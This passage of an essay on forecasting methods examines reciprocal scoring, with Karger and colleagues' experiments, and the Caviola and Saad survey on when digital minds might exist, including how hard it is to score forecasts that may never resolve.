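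A forecaster's record on other rare events could still be relevant. If her 1% forecasts about coups, epidemics and industrial accidents come true once in 10,000 times, a reader has some reason to suspect that her 1% forecast about AI is also too high. How strong that reason is depends on whether she judges AI the same way she judges the other events, which her record on those events can't show.

### Paying people to predict other people's forecasts

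Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its distant questions, scores forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the median of the other group, whose answers they can't see. A forecaster who expects the other group to study the question carefully does best by studying it carefully too.

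Rewarding forecasters for matching one another can fail if they expect each other to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling leads to 500 million. If two of them say zero, the third loses the prize by answering 500 million, even if she did the modelling. Each of the three answers is therefore stable, because nobody gains by departing from the answer they expect the others to give. But only 500 million is stable if everyone knows that one of the three people always does the modelling and believes that anyone who does it will reach the same number.

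In a more general model, a forecaster who reports *f* loses α(*f* − θ)² for missing the truth θ and π(*f* − *m*)² for missing the average forecast *m* of the others, where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Her best answer is an average of what she believes is true and what she expects others to say, weighted by α and π. If she thinks the others have unbiased evidence like her own, she expects their average to match her estimate, so she reports it honestly. But if she thinks a risk is 3%, expects the others to say 0.4%, and π is three times α, her best answer is (3% + 3 × 0.4%)/4, or 1.05%.

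Karger and colleagues tested the method with 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Each person answered ten questions about figures for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil, by giving five percentiles from the 5th to the 95th. The researchers randomly offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. People in a third group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. Seventeen superforecasters answered as well, also for accuracy prizes. Errors in the table are in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, and lower is better:

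| Group | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, all five percentiles | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On central forecasts, people who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those who tried to match reality (*p* = 0.40). Those matching the superforecasters did slightly worse when all five percentiles were scored (*p* = 0.03). Both groups were more accurate than the lottery group, so rewarding forecasters for predicting other people's answers seems to make them work harder and forecast more accurately.

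But all of these questions resolved in less than four weeks. Superforecasters are good at such questions, so a participant had little better way to guess their forecast of the oil price than to forecast the price itself. For extinction by 2100, nobody knows whether the panel's median is near the truth, and a participant may predict that median better by finding out what the panel usually thinks than by estimating the risk. In a second study, two teams, each of about a dozen strong forecasters, used the method to rank policies against COVID-19. Karger and colleagues consider the ranking sound in hindsight, but they couldn't score it as they had scored the oil price forecasts because it concerned what would have happened under policies that the United States hadn't adopted.

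The score's main weakness is that it can't detect an error everyone shares. If both groups overestimate a risk by a factor of ten, everyone can still get a perfect score. The model rules this out by assuming that each person's evidence is unbiased. It also assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this for AI because they think there is little evidence to find.

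Private knowledge is also a problem, because a forecaster has no incentive to use a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure foreign-language article, but they help less when it is an unpublished result at an AI company, which everyone outside the company will probably miss.

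These weaknesses make one XPT result hard to interpret. The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risk estimates than the rest, which could mean that careful thinkers find AI less dangerous, or that people with typical opinions are good at guessing what is typical. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using scores for predicting others' answers to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. They also think forecasting tournaments would be well worth their cost even if they improved planning only one to five years ahead, which doesn't depend on anyone being able to forecast as far as 2100.

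### Claims that may never resolve

Forecasts about whether humanity will survive to 2100 can't be scored yet, but the answer will be clear by then. Some claims about AI may remain unsettled even after their deadline. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025, about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants included researchers on digital minds, AI researchers and policy experts, philosophers and other academics, and a few professional forecasters. They were asked to count only systems with at least roughly the same capacity for welfare as a typical human.

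The median participant put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that someone will ever create one at 73%. The median chance that digital minds would exist by a given date rose from 4.5% for 2025 to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040, then reached 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100. The 2025 estimate still can't be scored, even though that year has passed, because no accepted test shows whether any existing system has experiences.

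Caviola and Saad also asked participants to guess the median answer of their own expert group to the question about 2040, and took accuracy on such guesses into account when they paid participants:

| Group | Participants | Actual median for 2040 | Average guess of that median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 20 | 35% | 33.2% |
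| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30.4% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

The AI experts' average guess was 18 percentage points too low (*p* = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest that these experts may have thought they knew something their colleagues didn't, or felt it was unwise to voice such expectations at work and so rarely heard others voice them. They add that the experts may have overlooked how far a survey on digital minds attracts people who think digital minds are coming.

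Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33% on average, although their actual medians ran from 15% to 50%. The academics look well informed about their colleagues and the AI experts badly informed, perhaps only because the academics' median happened to be close to the figure that nearly everyone guessed. The academics would have scored higher under reciprocal scoring, but that would not have shown whether 35% is a better estimate than 50%.

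Caviola and Saad checked whether people who predicted their peers' answers well had different views on digital minds. Of about 50 correlations, four were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Better predictors tended to expect the total welfare capacity of digital minds to grow faster once the first one existed. Caviola and Saad find this pattern suggestive but note that a participant could predict the others well just by working out who had been invited.

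If there is a fact about which systems have experiences and science eventually discovers it, the AI experts' 50% is an ordinary forecast that resolves late. Researchers in 2070 could score it by looking back at the machines of 2040. If there is a fact but no possible evidence of it, one answer may be better than another, but nobody will ever find out which.

Some participants doubted that there is a fact about whether digital minds are possible. One replied that the question may have no answer, or that people may be thinking about it in a flawed way. Others thought it might be indeterminate how words like "experience" apply to machines. On this view, a probability for digital minds by 2040 isn't a forecast of anything. The survey also records the same 50% for a person who is unsure whether the technology will arrive in time and for one who expects the technology but doubts that the question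 makes sense, although their views are very different.

Researchers could substitute a question that will resolve, as LEAP did for AGI, such as whether most members of an expert panel will agree in 2040 that digital minds exist. That forecast could be scored, but the experts might agree and be wrong. However well they understand the machines, they might also still disagree because they hold different theories of consciousness.

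Even without outcomes, readers can catch some careless answers by checking whether a person's estimates are consistent. For example, the chance that digital minds will be created by 2100 can't exceed the chance that they will ever be created, which can't exceed the chance that they are possible. The survey's medians of 65%, 73% and 90% pass this test, but 1%, 2% and 3% would too, so passing doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

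Caviola and Saad recommend that future surveys add questions whose answers will be known soon, such as whether rights for digital minds will become a prominent political issue within two years. Accuracy on these questions would show which participants understand politics and public opinion, but someone could understand both and still be no better than others at judging whether a computer can feel pain.
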